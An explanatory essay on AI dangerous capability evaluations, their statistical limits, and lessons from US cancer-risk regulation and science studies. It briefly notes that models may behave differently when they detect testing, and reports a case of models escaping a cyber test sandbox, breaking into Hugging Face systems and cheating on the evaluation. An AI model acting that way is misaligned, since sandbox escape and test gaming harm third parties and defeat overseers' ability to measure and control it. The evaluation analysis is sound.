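# Dangerous Capability Evaluations Between Science and Policy

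## What a dangerous capability evaluation can and cannot tell a regulator

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests usually cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and some also cover harm that a model might cause on its own. Companies run them before releasing a model, and several governments now have institutes that run them too. Since 2023, leading developers have also tied decisions to the results. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which added safeguards, restrictions or government involvement should begin, and they use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached one.

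Developers need such tests because nobody writes a model's abilities into it. Training produces them, and the developer learns afterwards what the model can do, "and sometimes not even then", as Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, put it. (Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California.)

A dangerous capability evaluation produces a score, but a regulator wants to know whether the model is safe to release. Getting from the score to an answer takes several steps, and some of them can't be done by testing. Regulators of radiation, food additives and pesticides faced the same problem decades earlier. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people produce and use scientific knowledge, developed a set of ideas from those cases, and philosophers of science have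 debated many of the same questions. These ideas apply fairly well to AI, but applying them requires some explanation of the tests first.

### The main kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a question set, a fixed list of questions with known answers on a subject such as laboratory troubleshooting or software flaws. The evaluator counts the model's correct answers. Question sets make it easy to compare models, and scores on them have risen substantially. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, reported that leading models beat expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

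An agent task gives the model tools and a goal. In a cyber evaluation, the model might get a command line and a small network of computers to break into, and the evaluator checks whether it got in. This format suits cyber because the whole operation happens on computers, so the test can closely resemble a real attack. CSIS cites an AISI finding from May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months.

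In expert red-teaming, a specialist such as a virologist or a professional hacker probes the model freely for days, trying to get dangerous help from it, and then judges how good that help was. Specialists may find things that no fixed test would have covered. But the result is a judgment that depends on who did the probing, and another team can't easily repeat it.

An uplift study compares one group of people who work on a harmful or stand-in task with the model to another group who work without it. The difference in their performance is the uplift. This kind of study comes closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know, but it is slow and expensive. The result also depends heavily on the choice of task, as two biology studies in the CSIS guide show. In one, nonexperts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people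 who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage procedure. Both results can be true, since writing a procedure and carrying it out are different skills. However, an odds ratio of 4.7 could mean a rise in the success rate from 10% to 34%, or from 1% to about 4.5%, and a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect.

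### From a score to a decision

Barnett and Thiergart describe a simple routine that developers' safety plans share. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that resemble the dangerous ones but are safe to run, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer acts, for instance by holding back the release; otherwise, the developer assumes the model is safe enough.

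That last inference hides a good deal. Spelled out, the reasoning from test to decision has six links:

1. The score: how many of the test's tasks the model completed.
2. The real capability: what the model could do outside the test, perhaps with better tools and a more determined user.
3. The threat pathway: whether that capability removes an obstacle that now stops a particular kind of person from doing a particular kind of harm.
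4. The likelihood of harm: how many such people there are, how often they would try, what else would stop them, and how bad a success would be.
5. The acceptable risk: how much of that danger a society should put up with in return for the model's benefits.
6. The action: release, release with safeguards, delay or refusal.

Each step from an evaluation score to the likelihood of harm is an empirical question, with a true answer even if no one can find it. These questions require different experts, since a machine-learning engineer can defend a score but has no special knowledge of how terrorist groups recruit chemists. How much risk to accept is a policy question. What action to take is also mostly a policy question, but it depends partly on how well a given safeguard would work, which is empirical.

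Impressive results most often mislead about the threat pathway. The CSIS guide describes this pathway in terms of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is everything that actor can use to reach it: money, materials, training, a laboratory. AI adds rungs to the ladder, but their value depends on what else the actor has. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment may bring a novice without centrifuges hardly any closer to a bomb, while the same explanation might be of real use to a state with a civilian nuclear programme. In the guide's biological example, researchers in August 2026 used AI models to design genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that kill bacteria), synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 that worked. This is a striking capability, but it took expert researchers, specially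 adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is much stronger evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory could do than of what an amateur could.

Evaluators have not settled how far their work should go beyond measuring capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, discussed this in San Diego in 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how what is measured could lead to harm in the world. Without a risk model, an evaluator measures only capability, and someone else has to work out how that capability could lead to harm and how likely the harm is.

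Thresholds can hide these links. Whoever writes a rule such as "if the model passes this test, stronger safeguards begin" has to judge who might misuse the model, how likely that is and how much risk is tolerable. The pass mark depends on those judgments, but the rule reads like a technical specification.

### Why a test can show a capability but not prove its absence

If a model breaks into a test network during an evaluation, anyone planning safeguards has to account for at least that level of capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability and argue that present methods cannot establish an upper bound.

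The main reason is elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. Nobody has a principled way to tell when they have reached that limit. The Barnett and Thiergart paper gives an example from a now-old model, GPT-4 Turbo. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. When a project called Naptime gave it a better set-up, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A regulator who relied on the first result would have underestimated the model's success rate on these flaws by a factor of at least fourteen, and nothing in that result would have revealed the error.

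Stand-in tasks add a separate doubt, because failure at one is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires success at it. If a model can't correct a standard laboratory protocol, for example, but there is another way to produce the same pathogen without that protocol, evaluators learn little from the failure. Evaluators who know the field as well as an attacker does can sometimes argue that no such alternative exists. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a poor score may reflect a model's response to being tested rather than a lack of ability.

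Scores can also be misleadingly high. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had found a way out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A score obtained this way does not show how well a model can do the intended tasks, but the break-in itself was stronger evidence of cyber capability than any result the test could have produced. CSIS treats the episode as a case of dangerous capability and loss of control occurring together.

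A negative result still has value despite these limits, and Barnett and Thiergart do not dismiss it outright. When the concern is human misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than the people who would misuse it, even if they do not find its true limit. Evaluators can have more time, versions of the model without safety training, and permission to train it further on the dangerous task, while an ordinary attacker has a monitored connection to the public version. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) or the developer publishes them, and their advantage over a well-funded state is not large in any case. The comparison with attackers does not help when the concern is a model acting on its own, because there is no human attacker to outdo.

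Forecasting is harder still. Developers hope to catch precursor capabilities, milder skills that should appear before dangerous ones, and to stop in time. That works only if the precursors come first and leave enough time to run an evaluation before the dangerous skills appear. Barnett and Thiergart see no good reason to assume either. A single improvement in training could produce both the mild and the dangerous skill at once.

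As a remedy, Barnett and Thiergart argue that any regulation relying on evaluations should require developers to publish the assumptions behind them, including that the evaluators considered every relevant threat, that the stand-in tasks are valid and that the elicitation was adequate. Developers should then justify each assumption, and outside experts should review the justifications. The disclosure requirement is easy to accept, because it takes little effort and lets a regulator see which assumptions are weak. The justification requirement goes much further, because development would have to stop where the justifications fall short, and the same paper says that nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions. Applied literally, the proposal would halt a good deal of work because of what evaluators don't know. That may be the right policy, but it depends on a judgment about who should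 bear the burden of proof, which no evaluation result could settle.

### A worked example

Even flawless testing can leave a regulator's decision open. Suppose evaluators give a model 60 independent attempts at one dangerous task, and it fails every time. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

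(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 4.9%. If it were higher, they would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Suppose a regulator can require a precaution that costs 1 unit per user attempt and stops the harm completely. Without it, each success causes a loss of 100 units. The expected loss per attempt is 100 × *p*, so the precaution is worth taking whenever *p* is above 1%. The test has ruled out rates above 4.9% but not rates between 1% and 4.9%, so it can't show that the precaution is unnecessary. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would have no successes in 60 attempts about 55% of the time.

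If each success instead causes a loss of 10, the precaution is worth taking only if the success rate is above 10%. The same 60 failures are then more than enough to clear the model, and 29 would have sufficed. The result changes only because the estimated loss from a success has changed, and the evaluators did not supply that estimate.

More testing would help, at a price. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the evaluators would need about 299 clean attempts. The number depends on how much confidence the regulator demands, which is also a choice:

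| Confidence demanded | Upper bound after 60 clean attempts | Clean attempts needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5% | 92 |
| 95% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 99% | 7.4% | 459 |

The calculation leaves out a great deal, above all the effect of better elicitation. The 4.9% applies only to this model with these prompts and these tools. With a weak enough set-up, someone running CyberSecEval 2 could have recorded hundreds of clear failures from a model that would have been a competent attacker with Naptime's set-up. More attempts reduce the statistical error but not the error from weak elicitation.

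Sixty runs with the same faulty prompt are closer to one independent test than to sixty. The test task is also only a stand-in for a real attack. Real attackers try again after failing, and at a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real precautions don't stop every attack. The people who pay for a precaution are rarely the ones who would suffer the loss, so adding the two together as if they fell on the same party is disputable.

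### Questions that science can state but not answer

In the example, running 299 attempts is only a nuisance, but with higher stakes the number required becomes impossible to run. If the harm from a success were a million times the burden of the precaution, the threshold would be one in a million, and clearing it would take about three million attempts without a success.

Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described the same problem in his 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science*, using the genetic effects of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies had accepted for the public, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Checking that directly would take about 8 billion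 mice at 95% confidence, and still 195 million at 60% confidence.

Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific because they are questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science can't answer. He argued that no experiment of finite size can prove that anything in the environment is totally harmless. His second case, a catastrophic reactor accident, resembles AI evaluation more closely. Engineers estimated its probability by listing the ways components could fail and multiplying the probabilities, and got figures of around one in ten million per reactor per year. Testing that estimate directly would have required something like running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, which was impractical. Nor could anyone prove that the list of failures was complete, and an evaluator listing the ways someone might misuse a model has the same problem.

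Weinberg used the word for several different things, however. The mouse question is merely too expensive to answer. Predicting what one individual will do is hard because people vary so much. Priorities among fields of research are matters of value, which more money would not settle. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, complained that Weinberg's examples mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer *yet*. This distinction is useful for AI. Whether elicitation has found a model's limit looks like a question science cannot answer yet. Barnett and Thiergart tie their pessimism to the current approach, which judges a model only by its behaviour, and a way of reading capabilities from a model's internals might make the question answerable. Better instruments will never settle how much risk to accept, because that is a matter of value.

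For policy, Weinberg proposed a division of labour in which scientists first answer everything that science can answer. Disputes over the remaining, trans-scientific questions could go to adversary procedures, which are hearings where each side's experts face questions before a board with the power to decide. Choices of value should go to politics. This scheme depends on being able to tell where the science stops, and on that point coming at the end of the scientific work rather than in the middle.

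### How much evidence is enough

An argument in Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) suggests that dangerous capability evaluation lies between science and policy. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one must decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be, Rudner wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". We want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. This judgment of seriousness is ethical, and scientists make it while doing science.

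Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that this risk arises throughout research. She examined studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and found that scientists made choices involving inductive risk when they selected methods, handled data and interpreted results.

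Her best example is a study of dioxin in rats, published by toxicologists at Dow Chemical in 1978. The rats were dosed for two years, and regulators came to rely on the study's counts of liver tumours in females. A pathologist re-read the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980. In 1990 seven pathologists read them again at the request of the paper industry, disagreed about how to classify what they saw, and settled it by majority vote. The three readings of the same slides gave three different tumour counts. Pathologists had to judge borderline growths, and would underestimate the danger if they called them all benign or overestimate it if they called them all malignant. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so they could tell which slides came from rats given more dioxin. After the 1990 reading,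 Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

The study was also too small, with 50 rats at each dose, to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Larger groups would have reduced the risk of both over-regulation, which burdens industry, and under-regulation, which harms health. But a two-year study with only 200 rats already cost about $3 million, so someone had to choose which error to tolerate.

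An obvious and good reply is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Richard Jeffrey argued this in 1956, and Ernan McMullin later wrote, in a passage Douglas quotes, that such practical stakes "are irrelevant to theoretical science proper". Rudner had anticipated the reply and answered that reporting a probability of *p* already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is *p*. The philosopher Gregor Betz has since strengthened the reply. He argues that scientists need not commit themselves to a precise probability, because they can hedge a finding, or make it conditional on stated assumptions, until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. He points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a body that works this way.

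In this example, the evaluators can report "no successes in 60 attempts" without calling the model safe or unsafe, or even choosing a 95% confidence level. Each official can then decide whether that evidence is enough. An official who expects a loss of 10 clears the model, one who expects a loss of 100 does not, and the evaluators have taken no side between them. The reply therefore resolves the problem of choosing a confidence level, but inductive risk involves more than that choice.

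Evaluators have a harder task when the official asks for the probability of success rather than an upper bound on it. To get an expected success rate from 60 failures, they have to assume how likely various rates were before the test. If they treat all rates as equally likely, the expected rate is 1 in 62, or 1.6%. Under another standard assumption, which gives more weight to rates near zero and near one, it is 0.8%. When a success causes a loss of 100, the precaution is worth taking at 1.6% but not at 0.8%. Betz would advise reporting both figures with their assumptions. That seems right, but it leaves the official with the statistical question of which assumption to accept.

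Grading poses a worse problem. Suppose that in two of the 60 attempts the model got nearly to the end, and a grader could fairly score them as failures or as successes. The upper bound is 4.9% if they count as failures and about 10.1% if they count as successes, which is just over the threshold even for the official who expects a loss of only 10. This is the rat-liver problem again, and the official won't know about it unless the evaluators mention it. They could mention this choice, but not every one like it, because a long evaluation contains hundreds. Deciding which ones deserve a regulator's attention requires thinking about the consequences of an error. Douglas argues this against Jeffrey and McMullin, noting that the people who use the results can't weigh risks that never come to light.

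The most important condition concerns elicitation. Strictly, the finding is that the success rate is below 4.9% *if* the elicitation was as good as an attacker's would be. That statement is sound, and it declares its assumption as Barnett and Thiergart want. But the official's decision depends on whether the condition holds, and the official usually knows far less about elicitation than the evaluators do. So the official asks them whether it was good enough, and they face Rudner's question again. An official can avoid asking by following a default assumption, a rule adopted in advance for what to assume where evidence is missing. Whoever writes that rule then makes the value judgment instead of the evaluators.

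Two other papers find the same weakness. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies to Betz that the climate panel still has to translate its claims for its audience. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* traces the problem to the form in which advisers have to report. UK AISI records the testing bodies' agreement that evaluators should spell out their uncertainties and also that their headline findings should be easy for non-specialists to understand. These aims are in tension, and evaluators make a judgment about each condition they leave out of the headline.

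The reply is partly right. Evaluators can let officials decide how much risk is acceptable, and they probably should. But evaluators still have to decide how hard to try, how to grade a near miss and when to stop, and each of those decisions makes one kind of error more likely than the other.

### Who draws the line, and what counts as good enough

If the line between science and policy has no natural place, then people decide where to draw it, and their choice affects who has a say. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this activity "boundary work." In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he studied how scientists describe science in public when they want something, setting aside the philosophers' question of what makes science special. In his account, boundary work wins scientists authority and jobs, denies both to rivals, and protects research from political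 interference.

Gieryn's leading example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and competed with the Church and with engineers for public esteem. When clergymen credited national prayer with the Prince of Wales's recovery from typhoid, Tyndall backed a proposal to make one hospital the object of the nation's prayers and compare its death rates before and after. The engineers were rivals because their steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to scientific research. Tyndall described science differently depending on which rival he wanted to distinguish it from. Gieryn concludes that science "is no single thing" and that its public image can be empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, as the occasion requires.

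Boundary work isn't necessarily dishonest, and in AI it can serve any of the parties. An evaluator who says "we only measure" stays out of political fights and makes the choice of stand-in tasks look technical. A company that presents its threshold as a scientific finding makes it harder for outsiders to argue that the threshold is too high. An official can say that the experts cleared the model, when all they reported was 60 failures.

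Sheila Jasanoff, a legal scholar and a founder of STS in the United States, asked why disputes of this kind are so common in regulation and so hard to settle. Regulatory science, which is science produced or assessed to support an official decision, works under different conditions from university research. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) compares the two, drawing on American disputes over food additives, ozone and a plant growth regulator. The table below is a condensed version of hers.

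| | Regulatory science | Research science |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Truths relevant to policy | Original and significant truths |
| Where it happens | Government and industry | Universities |
| Product | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished | Published papers |
| Incentive | Meeting legal requirements | Recognition and advancement |
| Time | Statutory deadlines, political pressure | Open-ended |
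| Options | Accept or reject the evidence | Accept it, reject it or wait for more |
| Answerable to | Congress, courts, the media | Professional peers |
| Checks | Audits, regulatory peer review, judicial review, legislative oversight | Formal and informal peer review |
| Standards | No fraud; approved protocols and agency guidelines; legal tests of sufficiency | No fraud; methods that peers accept; statistical significance |

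Jasanoff presents these as ideal types, and real work often mixes them. The row on options may matter most. A researcher with 60 clean attempts and a doubt about elicitation can run more. A regulator facing a release date can't wait without consequences, because the model is either released or held up in the meantime. Under such pressure, with methods still in dispute and a lot of money at stake, Jasanoff expects experts' attitudes to risk to influence how they read the data. She also expects opponents to attack each other's studies, since almost any study contains choices that a motivated critic can challenge.

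Dangerous capability evaluations face most of the pressures in the middle column but have few of its supports. Companies do much of the testing themselves, against a launch date, and may not publish all of it. The field has little like the approved protocols in the last row, so an AI developer mostly has to defend its method as well as its result, whereas a pesticide maker can point to the approved protocol it followed. According to UK AISI, the testing bodies in the international network agree that report templates would help but have not agreed on how flexible a template should be.

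If certainty is out of reach and experts' judgments are part of the evidence, a regulator can still ask for what Jasanoff calls a serviceable truth. She coined the term in 1990 and returned to it in *Serviceable Truths* (2015). Such a finding must pass scientific scrutiny, be solid enough to reason from, and assure the people exposed to the risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests "on the altar of an impossible scientific certainty". Her essay *Back from the Brink* (2017), in *Issues in Science and Technology*, defines it more briefly as a robust statement about the world with enough buy-in from both science and society to support a collective decision.

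The condition about exposed people matters most. It rules out the common practice of a company or an agency answering every worrying sign with a call for more research and carrying on meanwhile. With AI, people who want a model stopped can also demand certainty, because they can always point out that nobody has proved it harmless, and Weinberg showed that nobody ever will. Serviceable truth is a standard for deciding between these two positions.

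"Enough buy-in" is also a loose standard with no number attached, and a regulator in a hurry could use it to excuse thin evidence. It still helps to sort the cases when applied to the 60 attempts. If a success would cause a loss of 10, the result could serve, provided that the evaluators say how they elicited and graded the attempts and that people outside the company have reason to believe them. If a success would cause a loss of 100, the result could not serve, and saying that the model "passed" would be untrue in the sense that matters to the people at risk. Whether outsiders believe the evaluators, which the arithmetic leaves out, depends on who ran the test, who chose the threshold and who was free to object. Each way of arranging those roles loses trust with one group or another.

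## Cancer risk rules in the United States

American agencies faced these problems in the 1970s, when they began to regulate large numbers of chemicals that might cause cancer. They had little evidence. According to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents with cancer in humans. About 1,500 substances had reportedly caused cancer in animals, in studies of mixed quality. Of more than five million known substances, laboratories had tested only about 7,000. Researchers could not ethically dose people with a suspected carcinogen, and cancer takes so long to appear that studies of past exposure are difficult. Officials therefore mostly had to infer the danger to humans from experiments on rats and mice.

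### How the agencies tried to write rules

At first, Congress did not require agencies to estimate cancer risk. A 1958 law told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ban any food additive found to cause cancer, on the assumption that no dose was safe. The FDA only had to establish that the additive was a carcinogen.

This approach failed for livestock drugs. In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogenic animal drugs as long as no residue remained in the meat, but as chemists' instruments improved, it became clear that some trace always remains. From 1973 the FDA proposed to ignore any residue that gave a person less than a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. Ten years later it was using the method but had still not formally adopted the rule. Most of the dispute had been over how much testing drug makers would have to pay for.

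The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first addressed cancer risk in pesticides. Its lawyers condensed their expert witnesses' testimony into a list of "cancer principles", which implied that only a total ban would be acceptable. Scientists, industry and Congress all objected. In 1976 the EPA adopted guidelines less than a page long. Under these, it would first decide whether a substance posed a cancer risk, then use a numerical estimate of that risk to decide what to do about it.

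The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to stop re-arguing the same scientific questions for every chemical. Its 1980 rule ran to several hundred pages and fixed in advance how staff should interpret almost every kind of evidence that a substance causes cancer. By 1983, OSHA had not based any published assessment on the rule.

The agencies also differed in their access to data. Makers of new drugs, food additives and pesticides needed approval before selling them, so an agency could demand enough test results for a full assessment. For pollutants and other hazards already in circulation, agencies mostly had to find their own data. A government that can't delay the release of an AI model is closer to the position of the agencies that had to find their own data.

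### Two courts on the burden of evidence

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to phase down the lead in petrol. It acted under the Clean Air Act, which let it regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Ethyl Corporation and other companies challenged the order in court. The case was about lead poisoning, but it raised the same question as cancer rules about how much proof an agency needs before it acts. A panel sided with the companies, but the full court set that ruling aside and upheld the EPA by five votes to four. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) remarked on how deeply the two sides differed.

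In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the law was precautionary. Where the evidence is at the frontiers of knowledge, they wrote, "we will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". They also held that danger depends on both the likelihood and the severity of a harm, so a small chance of a grave harm could justify action. The judges gave weight to the EPA's own reading of the law and to Congress's deletion of a requirement for factual findings, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

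Four years later OSHA lost a similar case. It had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst.* (1980) describes the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million as "sketchy at best". OSHA relied instead on its general policy of presuming that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise.

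The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for himself and two colleagues on this point, put the burden on OSHA to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act.

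The illustration leaves agencies to set a threshold somewhere within a range that spans a factor of a million. It also compares the risk of a single drink with the risk of a habit. Someone who took four such drinks a day for 70 years would face a total risk of about one in 10,000, a hundred times the FDA's proposed cut-off. A threshold for cancer risk or AI misuse means little until someone specifies whether it applies per act, per person or per year.

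The two rulings interpret different laws, and they conflict less than they appear to. Stevens allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and he did not require scientific certainty. The main difference is that EPA could act on thin evidence under *Ethyl*, while the Benzene decision required OSHA to reach a minimum level of proof first.

The earlier example of 60 clean attempts shows how much this can matter. Suppose a success rate above 1% counts as a significant risk. A regulator working under *Ethyl* could probably require the precaution, because the test can't rule out rates of up to 4.9% and a success would be very harmful. A regulator working under the Benzene standard would have to show that the rate is more likely than not above 1%. If all rates were equally likely before the test, the chance that it is above 1% is 0.99^61, or about 54%, which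 narrowly meets the standard. Under the other common starting assumption, which favours rates near zero and near one, the chance is about 27%, which doesn't. The answer to what sounds like a factual question therefore depends here on a statistical assumption that the 60 attempts can't settle.

### What the Red Book proposed

Industry groups thought that policy was distorting the agencies' science. The American Industrial Health Council, a trade body, proposed a separate science panel, and a bill in Congress also sought to divide science from policy. Congress asked for a study of whether to separate risk analysis from regulation, whether one organisation should analyse risk for every agency, and whether all agencies should follow the same guidelines. The National Research Council published the study in 1983, and it soon became known as the Red Book.

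The committee used "risk assessment" for working out the health effects of exposure to a hazard, and "risk management" for weighing the possible responses and choosing one, taking account of costs, engineering and politics. It divided risk assessment into four steps:

1. Hazard identification: does the substance cause cancer or some other harm?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of harm change with the dose?
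3. Exposure assessment: how many people take in the substance, how much of it, and for how long?
4. Risk characterization: given the answers to steps 2 and 3, how much harm should we expect, and how uncertain is the estimate?

These steps became the standard framework. The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* later extended them from human health to ecological harm. An AI capability test functions mostly as the first step and may contribute to the second.

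The Red Book recommended "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and choosing what to do about them, but it rejected an organisational separation. The common memory of it as a call to separate science from policy is therefore only partly right. The committee argued that moving assessors to a separate organisation would not give them better data and would make them slower to respond to what regulators needed. Assessors and managers had to be able to talk to each other. Congress had already tried a separation in 1970, when it put the health experts OSHA was to rely on in a different department. The committee reviewed several such arrangements and found no clear advantage for any of them.

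The committee thought that risk assessment itself involved policy. It listed 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment at which an assessor has to make a judgment, such as whether to count benign tumours together with malignant ones. Several options are often scientifically reasonable at these points, and some are more cautious than others. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from decisions about whether a chemical is worth its risks. It wanted agencies to put each choice and the reason for it in writing, and to have independent scientists review major assessments before acting on them.

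### Default assumptions and the low-dose problem

The committee also recommended that agencies make many of these choices in advance. It called the resulting rules "inference guidelines", now usually called default assumptions in this field. The most important example concerns low doses.

Toxicologists give rats large doses because small ones would cause too few tumours to detect. Regulators care about the much smaller doses that people receive, so an assessor has to extend the dose-response curve far below the data. Using more animals helps only a little. The largest study on record as of 1983 used 24,000 animals and was designed to find the dose that raised tumour rates by 1%, but agencies often worried about risks between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Weinberg had made the same point about radiation and mice.

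Several mathematical models fit the high-dose data about equally well but give different risks at low doses. Suppose a dose gives cancer to 10% of rats. If risk is proportional to dose, a thousandth of that dose gives cancer to one rat in 10,000. If risk is proportional to the square of the dose, the smaller dose gives cancer to one rat in 10 million. If the chemical has no effect below some threshold, the smaller dose may cause no cases.

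The National Research Council used a real example from a 1981 study of dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen. Assessors applied three models to find the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The last column below shows the risk each model implies at 2.7 parts per billion (ppb), assuming that risk is proportional to dose at these levels in the first two models.

| Model | What it assumes | Dose for a one-in-a-million risk | Cancers per million rats at 2.7 ppb |
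|---|---|---|---|
| One-hit | One interaction with a cell can start a cancer | 0.03 ppb | about 90 |
| Multistage | A cell passes through several stages to become cancerous | 0.04 ppb | about 68 |
| Multihit | A cancer needs several interactions | 2.7 ppb | 1 |

The estimated risk therefore changes by a factor of 90 with the choice of model. (The Red Book misstates the direction, describing the risk per unit of dose as lower under the first two models.) Converting doses from animals to humans can change the estimate by up to another factor of 35. Scientists can rule out some curves on biological grounds, but in 1983 they could not tell which of the remaining ones was right. One large experiment seemed to show a threshold for bladder cancer, until analysts replotted the data at a finer scale and found that tumours increased with dose even at the lowest levels.

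An agency can settle the matter for the time being with a default assumption. It might require assessors to use the multistage model unless they have good evidence that a particular chemical behaves differently. The agency still makes a value judgment, but it does so once and in public, and companies know what to expect.

The case for separating assessment from management rests largely on this timing. Without a default, an official can pick the multihit model to spare a profitable chemical or the one-hit model to ban another, and call either choice scientific. The committee warned that such influence would seriously undermine the integrity of an assessment, and that even the appearance of it would discredit the resulting regulation. An agency that sets its default before it knows which chemical comes next can't choose the default to suit the result it wants. This argument works even if the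 line between science and policy is partly artificial.

A rigid default can force assessors to ignore good evidence about a particular substance, so the committee wanted its guidelines to allow exceptions. Cautious defaults also compound, so three assumptions that each overstate the risk tenfold together overstate it a thousandfold. The federal government's *Regulatory Program of the United States Government* quoted the Red Book's distinction with approval and then objected that "worst case" assumptions were distorting risk assessment. On this view, caution belongs in risk management, where officials can weigh it against cost. But an assessor still has to use some curve, and no choice of curve is neutral between over- and under-regulation.

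### Labels, disguises and lost credibility

*Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) examines disputes like this one over carcinogen regulation. Jasanoff described a cycle in which opponents expose the weak points of a scientific claim during rule-making, and the agency then has to rebuild a plausible scientific rationale or its decision will lack legitimacy. According to Jasanoff, scientists, officials and interest groups all have a stake in who gets to interpret the evidence. They use terms such as "trans-science", "science policy", "risk assessment", "risk management" and "peer review" to draw the boundary between science and policy where it suits them, which is an example of what Gieryn called boundary work.

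The label given to the choice of a low-dose model affects who can claim the right to make it. If the choice is called "risk assessment", in the sense of pure science, then scientists should make it, and a company that distrusts the EPA's staff can ask for outside scientists. If it is called "science policy", officials can claim it as theirs. "Peer review" gives authority to whoever counts as a peer, though the term sounds neutral, and toxicologists from a university, industry and an agency may read the same slides differently.

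In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1995) accused the agencies of exaggerating the part science plays in setting standards in order to avoid accountability for policy choices. For example, an agency may openly choose a goal, such as no more than one cancer per million people. It then presents the permitted concentration of a chemical as something its scientists calculated from that goal, although the calculation depends on a low-dose model that nobody can verify. Wagner thought that some agencies did this unintentionally and others deliberately.

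Agencies have incentives to present policy assumptions as scientific findings. Politicians find it harder to attack a number that seems to come from a laboratory, fewer members of the public feel able to comment on it, and courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. The Benzene decision may have strengthened these incentives. OSHA had openly stated its assumption about carcinogens as a policy, and the Supreme Court struck down the limit based on it. The justices objected to the burden the policy put on industry, not to OSHA's openness, but a cautious agency lawyer could still have concluded that it was safer to present the next assumption as a finding.

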